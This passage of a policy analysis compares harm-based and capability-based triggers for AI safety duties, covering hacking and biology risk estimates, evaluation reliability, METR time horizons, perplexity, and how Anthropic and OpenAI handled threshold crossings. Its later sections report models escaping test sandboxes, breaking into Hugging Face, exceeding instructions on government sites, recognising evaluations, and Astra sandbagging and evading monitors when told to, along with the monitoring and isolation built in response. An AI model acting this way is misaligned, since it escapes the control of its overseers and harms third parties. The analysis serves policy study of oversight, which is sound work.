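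They are open about all this, and say they are confident only that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion for any plausible cost of cybercrime. This is probably right but less secure than they suggest, because varying the cost of cybercrime does not test their guess about extra attempts. If the model added a hundredth as many attacks as they assume, the total would be $0.68 billion. The estimate could also be far too low. If existing phishers used the model to raise their success rate from 10 to 12 percent, they would do another $16 billion of harm. The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. If that help prevented three-quarters of the harm in the first four rows of the attack table, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

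### Why there is no such figure for biology

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but would count casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. Help with one stage can therefore raise the risk much more than help with another, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. If a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack properly, a 1 percent chance of producing the agent and a 10 percent chance of releasing it effectively, the chance of completing all three stages is 1 in 2,000. A chatbot that made planning certain would only double that chance to 1 in 1,000, while one that raised the chance of production to 10 percent would increase it to 1 in 200.

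Existing tests mostly measure the planning and design stages, and models already score near the maximum on some of them. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers every stage, is still hard enough for current models and has been checked by several groups. The lack of past attacks is a deeper problem. Police, insurers and security companies have records of many network intrusions, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these numbers, but no one can check the estimates against real attacks.

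They therefore describe what a biological threshold would need, but do not propose one. For instance, it might apply once expert estimates showed that a model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack, with most of the increase in the practical stages. Without such a threshold, a harm rule cannot determine whether Birch's chatbot is too dangerous to release, even though companies' capability thresholds are more alike for biology than for any other risk.

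Anterola and colleagues do not use expected harm as the trigger for AI that automates AI research, because nobody can trace how such AI would cause harm. Instead, they propose a trigger of AI progress at five times its earlier rate for at least three months. They estimate that Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the earlier rate.

### When capability and harm disagree

A capability rule and a harm rule would treat two of the models in the hacking figures in opposite ways if the capability rule applied to any model that completes the whole simulated network attack at least once, and the harm rule applied to any model expected to cause more than $1 billion of harm a year.

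| | Mythos Preview, for vetted customers only | A weaker model, open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 6 | 0 |
| Does the capability rule apply? | Yes | No |
| Estimated added harm a year | $0.32 billion | $49.9 billion |
| Does the harm rule apply? | No | Yes |

Nearly all the harm from the weaker model comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Anterola and colleagues assume that it would encourage these crimes as much as Mythos Preview would. This is another guess, but a model does not need to be able to take over a company's network to write a convincing scam email.

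The harm rule works better for the weaker model, since $49.9 billion of fraud is worth preventing even if the technology is unimpressive. For the stronger model, the low estimate depends on the developer keeping control of the weights. If thieves published them, the expected harm would rise from $0.32 billion to $135.8 billion a year. A 1 percent annual chance of such a leak would add about $1.4 billion, enough on its own to exceed the limit. The factor of 0.001 for unskilled criminals allows for at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of such a leak.

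A duty to protect the weights should therefore depend on the model's capability, regardless of who has access today. Duties to filter requests or check customers can reasonably depend on expected harm, because they matter more when more people can use the model. Anterola and colleagues propose a capability threshold for hacking, which a model reaches once it can reliably complete the simulated attack. They say this threshold would still apply even if their dollar figures changed.

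### Duties on the organizations that use AI

A weak system can also cause harm when it is used for an important job. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. No compute or capability threshold for frontier models would have covered this tool, but a duty on hospitals to test such tools on their own patients might have revealed its failures.

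The EU's AI Act places duties on organizations that use "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on a system's purpose. These organizations must take measures to use each system according to its instructions. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that they do not have to prepare for new kinds of malicious use, such as someone hijacking an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself).

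Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) offer a more developed proposal in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They studied the AI Act and British rules for online content, data protection and financial services, and found that regulators usually assume a regulated company understands and controls its tools. That assumption fails with AI agents, because the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. Other companies in the supply chain also hold much of the relevant knowledge.

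Suppose Birch supplies a model, a small software firm turns it into an agent that decides on loans, and a bank uses the agent. Birch knows the model's typical faults but doesn't know that anyone will use it to judge borrowers. The bank, which knows its borrowers, may never hear about those faults. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and give the other companies duties based on their knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and capacity to prevent harm. Birch might then have to disclose the faults, the software firm to test the agent on loan decisions, and the bank to monitor the results and switch the agent off if necessary.

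These duties also scale, but with an actor's knowledge and control instead of the model's power. They suit ordinary commercial uses because one customer may use a model to write birthday poems while another uses the same model to reject mortgage applications. Microsoft, which funded the research, would benefit as a supplier if its customers remained primarily responsible, though it would also take on some of the new duties.

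The need for rules on users is growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure and operators are adopting it faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company that lets an AI system control its network should be able to run the network without that system, whichever model it uses.

### Strengthening society's defenses

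Another alternative to restricting models is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) was an early call for it, when most proposals focused on identifying dangerous capabilities and controlling access to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that work even when an attacker has one.

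Kapoor and Narayanan make the fullest case against limiting what AI companies may release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue partly from fairness, because such limits burden toolmakers and their honest customers to stop a few criminals. Most of their argument is practical. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and publicly available models are at most months behind the best ones. A policy that relies on a few companies keeping dangerous abilities to themselves could fail if a single discovery made training cheaper.

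Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with earlier tools that find security flaws automatically, far faster than people can. Attackers could download these tools for free, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems and gained more from the tools. To protect against attackers who use AI, they recommend testing the security of hospitals, schools and power grids, paying people who report flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures also protect against attackers who use no AI.

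Anterola and colleagues assume that ransomware and similar attacks on large firms would cost $100 billion a year without AI, and that the model adds $12 billion. Under these assumptions, removing all of the model's contribution would save $12 billion, while better defenses that halved the success rate of all such attacks would save $56 billion.

But defenses take time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires many agencies, legislators and businesses to cooperate, and that the American government is bad at this. They expect a difficult transition in which poorly defended hospitals and schools are at real risk. They also accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. This brings them closer to supporters of capability thresholds than their rhetoric suggests. A few months' delay may be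 long enough to fix the worst flaws in a hospital's computers, though not to replace them.

Resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, which Kapoor and Narayanan count as an advantage. This is also a weakness, because hospitals and taxpayers would pay for protection against a danger that those companies created and profit from. Developers should therefore pay for some of these defenses, perhaps through a levy that rises with the capability of their models.

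### Unforeseen uses and harms before release

A common objection to making developers of general-purpose models answer for expected harm is that they cannot foresee every use. Koessler and colleagues accept this but reply that a regulator can specify which harms count, much as courts do not hold people liable for everything they cause. They would focus on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company between the developer and the victim could be held responsible instead. This limit seems sensible, because Birch can certainly expect someone to ask its chatbot for help with a pathogen, even though it cannot be expected to know how a bank will treat its borrowers.

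Rules about use work better for ordinary uses that nobody predicted, because a bank learns about a new use as soon as it adopts one. But they restrain only people who obey them. A poisoner will not file the risk assessments that a bank will, so only the companies that supply the model, the materials or the equipment can intervene beforehand.

Duties on customers also don't address harm that occurs before a model has customers. OpenAI had not yet released the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A harm calculation can also miss harm before release. That month, Anterola and colleagues set the release factor for internal use at about zero. They had considered misuse by staff, intrusion and theft, but not a model that attacks someone on its own.

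One remedy is to treat the developer as a user. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act defines deployment as using a system, which could cover a company's own research. But this reading would cover only companies based in the EU and the European staff of foreign ones. The principle that Reed and colleagues apply to supply chains has no geographic limit. Under that principle, the developer would bear the whole duty before release, because it alone contributes to the risk, knows about it and controls it.

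## Whether capability can be measured in time to trigger a duty

Before release, a developer is better placed than anyone else to know what its model can do, but even the developer may not know. A capability threshold binds only if someone can detect that a model has crossed it, and soon enough to have safeguards ready. Capability evaluations are often unreliable, and the most informative ones take so long that a stronger model may replace the one being tested before they finish.

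### How an evaluation goes wrong

Developers evaluate a model to learn what a determined user could get out of it, but testers will underestimate it if they write poor instructions, leave out useful tools or stop it too early. In the simulated network attack described earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words in which they read and write. A tester with a much smaller budget might have concluded that the same models were harmless. Anterola and colleagues sensibly include the token budget in their proposed threshold for hacking.

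Chance also affects the results when a model gets only a few attempts. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at the simulated attack. But a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. When every new model gets nearly full marks, a test cannot distinguish a model just above the threshold from one far beyond it. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI has acknowledged that this happened to a set of long questions about biological threats. On a harder virology test, the leading models score about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent. That test can still rank models, but it can no longer be used to show that the leading models know less than experts. Replacing old tests takes a lot of specialists' time. If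 two specialists had to attempt each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours, they would spend 3,200 hours in total before anyone had tested a model.

A high score may also be a poor measure of how much a model helps people in practice. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write many biology tests in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next or notice that an answer is wrong. Benchmark results and practical performance also seem to differ in software and research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that benchmarks suggest models can complete with the length that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside their companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam had to reconstruct the benchmark figures from other scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful,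 but a gap that large is unlikely to come entirely from the method.

A model may also recognize a test and change its behavior. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily hiding an ability, and alignment evaluations examine behavior rather than skill. Still, a low score on a capability test is less reassuring if the model may have known it was being tested.

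Among these errors, poor instructions and concealment make a model look weaker than it is, while tests of textbook knowledge can make it look more useful to a novice than it is. A developer therefore cannot correct for all of them by adding a few points to every score.

### Trials with people

The most direct test of whether a model helps people is to give it to some of them and not to others. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest and longest of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. In its main result, 4 of 77 novices with chatbots finished, compared with 5 of 76 without. By a standard approximation, this is compatible with anything from a fall of 9 percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of 6, which would nearly double it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had.

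The chatbots did help with one task, growing cells in culture, where people who used them needed less time and fewer attempts to succeed. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials give participants more training in using the models, which would show what a more practiced user could achieve.

Other trials did not include laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise by the research institute RAND, which found no statistically significant difference in viability between attack plans that people made with a model and plans they made with only the internet. Anthropic's own trials scored the laboratory protocols that people produced. Scores rose 1.82-fold with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with help from Opus 4.5, just below the twofold level that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors.

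That sequence is weak evidence, because the samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals. If the margin of error were 0.3, the true figure for Opus 4.5 could be from 1.67 to 2.27. Anterola and colleagues add that Opus 4.6 might have done worse because it recognized the trial.

Anthropic acknowledged the general problem when it revised its policy in February 2026, saying it had found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

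### How much warning a developer needs

The delay matters because models improve so quickly. METR tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over t months, the time horizon therefore grows by a factor of

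2^(t / 3.6)

This gives 1.8-fold growth in three months and 3.2-fold growth in six. If a developer reviews its models every six months and needs safeguards in place at some threshold, it has to act when a model reaches about a third of that threshold. Otherwise, newer models could cross the threshold before the next review.

The time needed to run tests and install safeguards adds to the delay caused by the gap between reviews. Suppose Birch tests its models every three months, each round of tests takes two months, and installing new filters takes one. If a model passes the threshold just after one round begins, the filters may not be working until six months later. Security that takes two years to build requires far more warning.

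The table shows when a developer would have to act if the threshold were a time horizon of 40 hours. The last column allows for measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that differences between the people METR timed could shift a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

| Total delay | Growth during the delay | Act when the time horizon is | Act when it is, if measurements may be 2.3 times too low |
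|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 10 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 13 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 24 months | 102-fold | 24 minutes | 10 minutes |

Public models have reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so even a developer with a three-month delay should have started preparing. At the current pace, models will reach 40 hours in about two months.

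The trend is an average, and individual releases can exceed it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives time horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That 2.4-fold increase is larger than the 1.6-fold increase the current trend would predict, and a 1.8-fold margin would not have covered it. However, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. An interval that wide could not establish whether the model had crossed a 40-hour threshold.

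A developer can use a smaller margin if it holds back every new model until testing is finished. This works for release to customers, but it doesn't prevent theft or harm inside the company during the tests, or account for abilities that users discover later, so periodic reviews with a margin are still necessary. The margins in the table apply only to the kinds of tasks METR uses, since nobody has measured a comparable doubling time for help with pathogens.

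### Time horizons and composite scores

Because testing every dangerous ability takes so long, some researchers would rather track general capability as an early warning. Time horizons are attractive because hours of work are easy to understand and the growth rate is fairly reliable. When ErnestScribbler changed several of METR's assumptions, the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. An error of that size would put the margin for a six-month delay between 2.9 and 3.6, which matters much less than the uncertainty about any one model's position.

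Difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Time horizons are also less informative about work that is hard to check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A model with a 27-hour time horizon in software may have a much shorter one for choosing research directions or working out why an experiment failed.

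A composite index combines many tests into one score, so it depends less on any single kind of task. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later model o3. That 22-point difference is hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a small step in score may be a large step in ability, or the reverse.

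Unequal units are a much bigger problem for a rule based on how fast the score is rising than for a simple threshold. A rule that applies at a score of 150 depends only on models that score above 150 being more capable than models that score below it.

### The rate of progress

Such rules exist because the speed of progress determines how long everyone else has to prepare. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and METR has tried to measure that pace inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The confidence interval is about 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well to either side of the threshold.

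Outsiders cannot easily check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR itself thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, offers another explanation. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason before answering, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same change later. If so, the doubling of its pace would be a one-time event. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures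 it examined, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily train models on problems with checkable answers.

A rate trigger also tends to apply late. Under Anterola and colleagues' proposal, the duty would begin only after three months of progress at five times the normal rate, when developers would already have made 15 months' worth of normal progress. If time horizons normally doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown 18-fold by then. A lower multiple or a shorter period would give earlier warning, but with measurements this noisy it would also cause more false alarms.

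### Perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

To calculate perplexity, a researcher gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each actual next word or word fragment. The average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a better model has a lower perplexity. If a model gave the correct next words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss would be about 1.39 and the perplexity would be e^1.39, or 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as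 if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, avoids several problems with other tests. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, well before anyone could run a laboratory trial. The model receives no instructions, so poor ones cannot affect the result. Models are also a long way from predicting all text perfectly, so scores still have room to improve.

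OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year at first and about 14 percent a year later.

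In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that the graph bends because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. This seems at least as likely as AI having made AI research seven times faster, since a company catching up would produce the same bend. The graph may also exaggerate the change, because OpenAI used only a small sample of text.

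A more serious weakness is that a duty triggered by perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress made in the years before the bend. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Over that period OpenAI's models learned to reason through problems and work as agents, mostly because of training after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity, though their index scores differed by 22 points.

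Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems through rewards. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic also thinks a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

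Perplexity has broken from its earlier trend in 2026, but composite indices have not, so whether a regulator sees a sharp acceleration this year depends on which measure it uses. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the difference, which is that models vary in how well they use additional output to work through a problem.

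Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Developers divide text into different fragments and train on different data, both of which change the score. They could agree on a common sample, but it would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well. An independent tester could hold the sample and test every company's model.

Perplexity would be most useful alongside a composite index. An unusual change in either would prompt closer tests for specific dangers. Neither can show whether Birch's chatbot could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Like training compute, they can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but they cannot determine which safeguards those models need.

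### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Supporters of capability thresholds can answer much of this, because a developer can apply the safeguards whenever it cannot rule the capability out, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. A developer that follows this rule gains nothing from running weak tests, because a weak test cannot rule the capability out.

This precaution blocks useful answers unnecessarily if the model turns out to be harmless. Suppose Birch's users ask a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people who want to poison someone. A filter that catches 90 percent of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would stop 90 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the chatbot could not have helped a poisoner, students and medical researchers would lose those answers with no gain in safety.

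Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on its cost. Suppose the chatbot, if dangerous, would cause $200 million of expected harm a year without protection. A filter that prevents all of this harm and costs $10 million, including the value of lost answers, is worthwhile if the chance that the chatbot is dangerous is above 5 percent. A delay that prevents the same harm but costs $100 million is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50 percent. If developers had to act whenever they couldn't exclude a capability, they would have to take both precautions even at a very low probability, despite the difference in cost.

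Anthropic found the safeguards for its first biological threshold affordable but doubts that those for higher thresholds will be. It cites a RAND report that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A single company may therefore be unable to afford precaution at the higher thresholds, where a mistake would do the most damage.

Precaution is also less persuasive to outsiders. Anthropic says its uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. A legislature may reasonably hesitate to impose a $100 million burden on an industry just because one company could not rule out a danger.

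Precautionary safeguards are supposed to be temporary, but they could easily become permanent. If Birch begins a trial in January and learns in August that its chatbot was harmless, it will probably have replaced that chatbot with a stronger one that it knows just as little about. Reducing the burden of the safeguards is therefore important, for example by letting verified researchers past the filters.

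It seems best to let doubt about a model's capabilities trigger safeguards that are light and easy to remove, and to require stronger evidence for more burdensome ones, such as long delays. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it calls for more caution than this rule provides, even though keeping them closed may be a heavy burden for a developer that planned to release them.

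## What developers did when their models reached a threshold

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models that might have crossed one of their thresholds, so we can compare what they promised with what they did. They generally added the safeguards they had promised, even without proof that a model was dangerous. Their promises to stop development have been much harder to interpret, let alone enforce.

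### The first activations, in 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards that none of its earlier models had needed. The company's policy at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it explained in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it could no longer clearly rule the ability out, which it had done for every earlier model. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

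Anthropic added classifiers that block extended help with such weapons, and it paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft, including a rule that two people had to approve access to them and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limit works because weights take up so much space. If they filled a terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second. At a hundredth of that speed, copying them would take almost four months, and someone would probably notice.

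Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed the security standard about a week before the release, so that it no longer covered sophisticated employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Greenblatt welcomed the new safeguards but objected to a company quietly weakening a standard just before it had to meet it. The objection is fair, because a duty doesn't constrain a company very much if the company can reduce it in the week it falls due. Still, the narrower standard may well have been more realistic, since a skilled insider is much harder to stop than an outside criminal.

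OpenAI took a similar step that summer. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2025, as the company's models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology. That classification was again a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

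Both companies chose caution when in doubt, and capability thresholds would be useless if they had not. But neither duty seems to have delayed a release for long, because the companies had prepared most of the safeguards in advance. These cases show that companies can keep a duty they imposed on themselves when doing so is not too burdensome, but they provide little evidence about whether companies would keep a duty to stop.

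### What OpenAI had promised for a Critical model

OpenAI's Astra was a harder test. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and develop working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI was concerned that a single person could use such a model to cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

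The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at this level until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It also requires additional safeguards during the development of models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

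In 2026, OpenAI built the model before it wrote the standard for checking it. It would have been sensible to write the standard first.

### Astra from July to November 2026

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. Astra was not involved, but the incident determined much of what followed.

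*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's safety framework already contained a warning that a model rated High for hacking might bypass the company's sandboxes or monitors, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against misaligned behavior only for large-scale internal deployment, and a test run arguably did not count as one.

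OpenAI responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters if they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

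Whether OpenAI had done enough depends on which passage applied. If Astra was only forecast to become Critical, additional safeguards were enough, but if it had already reached that level, OpenAI should have halted development until it had a standard. In 2025, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Under the same rule, Astra would have counted as Critical on August 7, and OpenAI would have had to halt development that day.

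A complete halt might not have been safer, though, because it would also have stopped the tests that OpenAI needed to find out how dangerous Astra was. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects to the more secure environments, which seems better than stopping everything. But its framework did not provide for a partial halt, so the company decided what to exempt as it went along.

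On August 18, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many projects involving Astra also remained paused, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In a separate post, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Forlini describes it as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

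OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite its framework to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect what future models could do. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to finish an update before any model became Critical. It had not promised to do so, but this is where the framework's text differs most clearly from what happened.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

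OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, it formally designated Astra as Critical and announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release, citing several test results. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test, based on the July incident, gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted this in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

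The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but it sets no numerical limit, so even someone who knew an attacker's exact chance of success could not tell from the framework whether it was acceptable. Suppose OpenAI's other filters stop nine-tenths of the 8.5 percent of requests that Astra does not refuse. Then 0.85 percent would succeed, and an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 57 percent chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much lower, because the test uses deliberately difficult requests and OpenAI can close an attacker's account.

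OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had also made its test environments more isolated. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

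For High and Critical models, the framework also requires that the case for their safeguards hold up even if OpenAI discovers that a model can undermine them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, gives mixed evidence on this. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. But Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. It could underperform on evaluations without detection when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when told to commit sabotage.

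OpenAI's main reply is that Astra did these things because testers instructed it to, and that it otherwise respects restrictions more reliably than Sol. This is relevant to how likely an unprompted attempt is, but the requirement concerns whether the monitors would catch one, and the reply does not show that they would.

The next pause came on September 25. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, says more specifically that OpenAI paused because it had found that an agent in a supposedly isolated training environment could reach the internet and had connected to another company's chatbot.

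OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models on October 23, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This time it barred internet access during frontier training. After the July incident, it had closed some connections but kept others for services such as logging and identity checks. It later used AI agents to attack these services and found that nearly all had flaws that allowed limited internet access.

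This discovery reflects well on OpenAI's testing, but it also means the company had restarted its largest run in August with environments that were less secure than it believed. The people who judged the safeguards sufficient were presumably acting in good faith, but they were wrong, and the framework gave them no test for deciding the question.

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These commitments are much more useful than a promise of sufficient safeguards because a tester can check whether they are met.

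### Whether the thresholds caused the pauses

The two-week pause in reinforcement learning is weaker evidence for capability thresholds than it first appears, because OpenAI has since explained that it paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to secure its research environments. The September pause also followed incidents, and no new model had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, although Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking.

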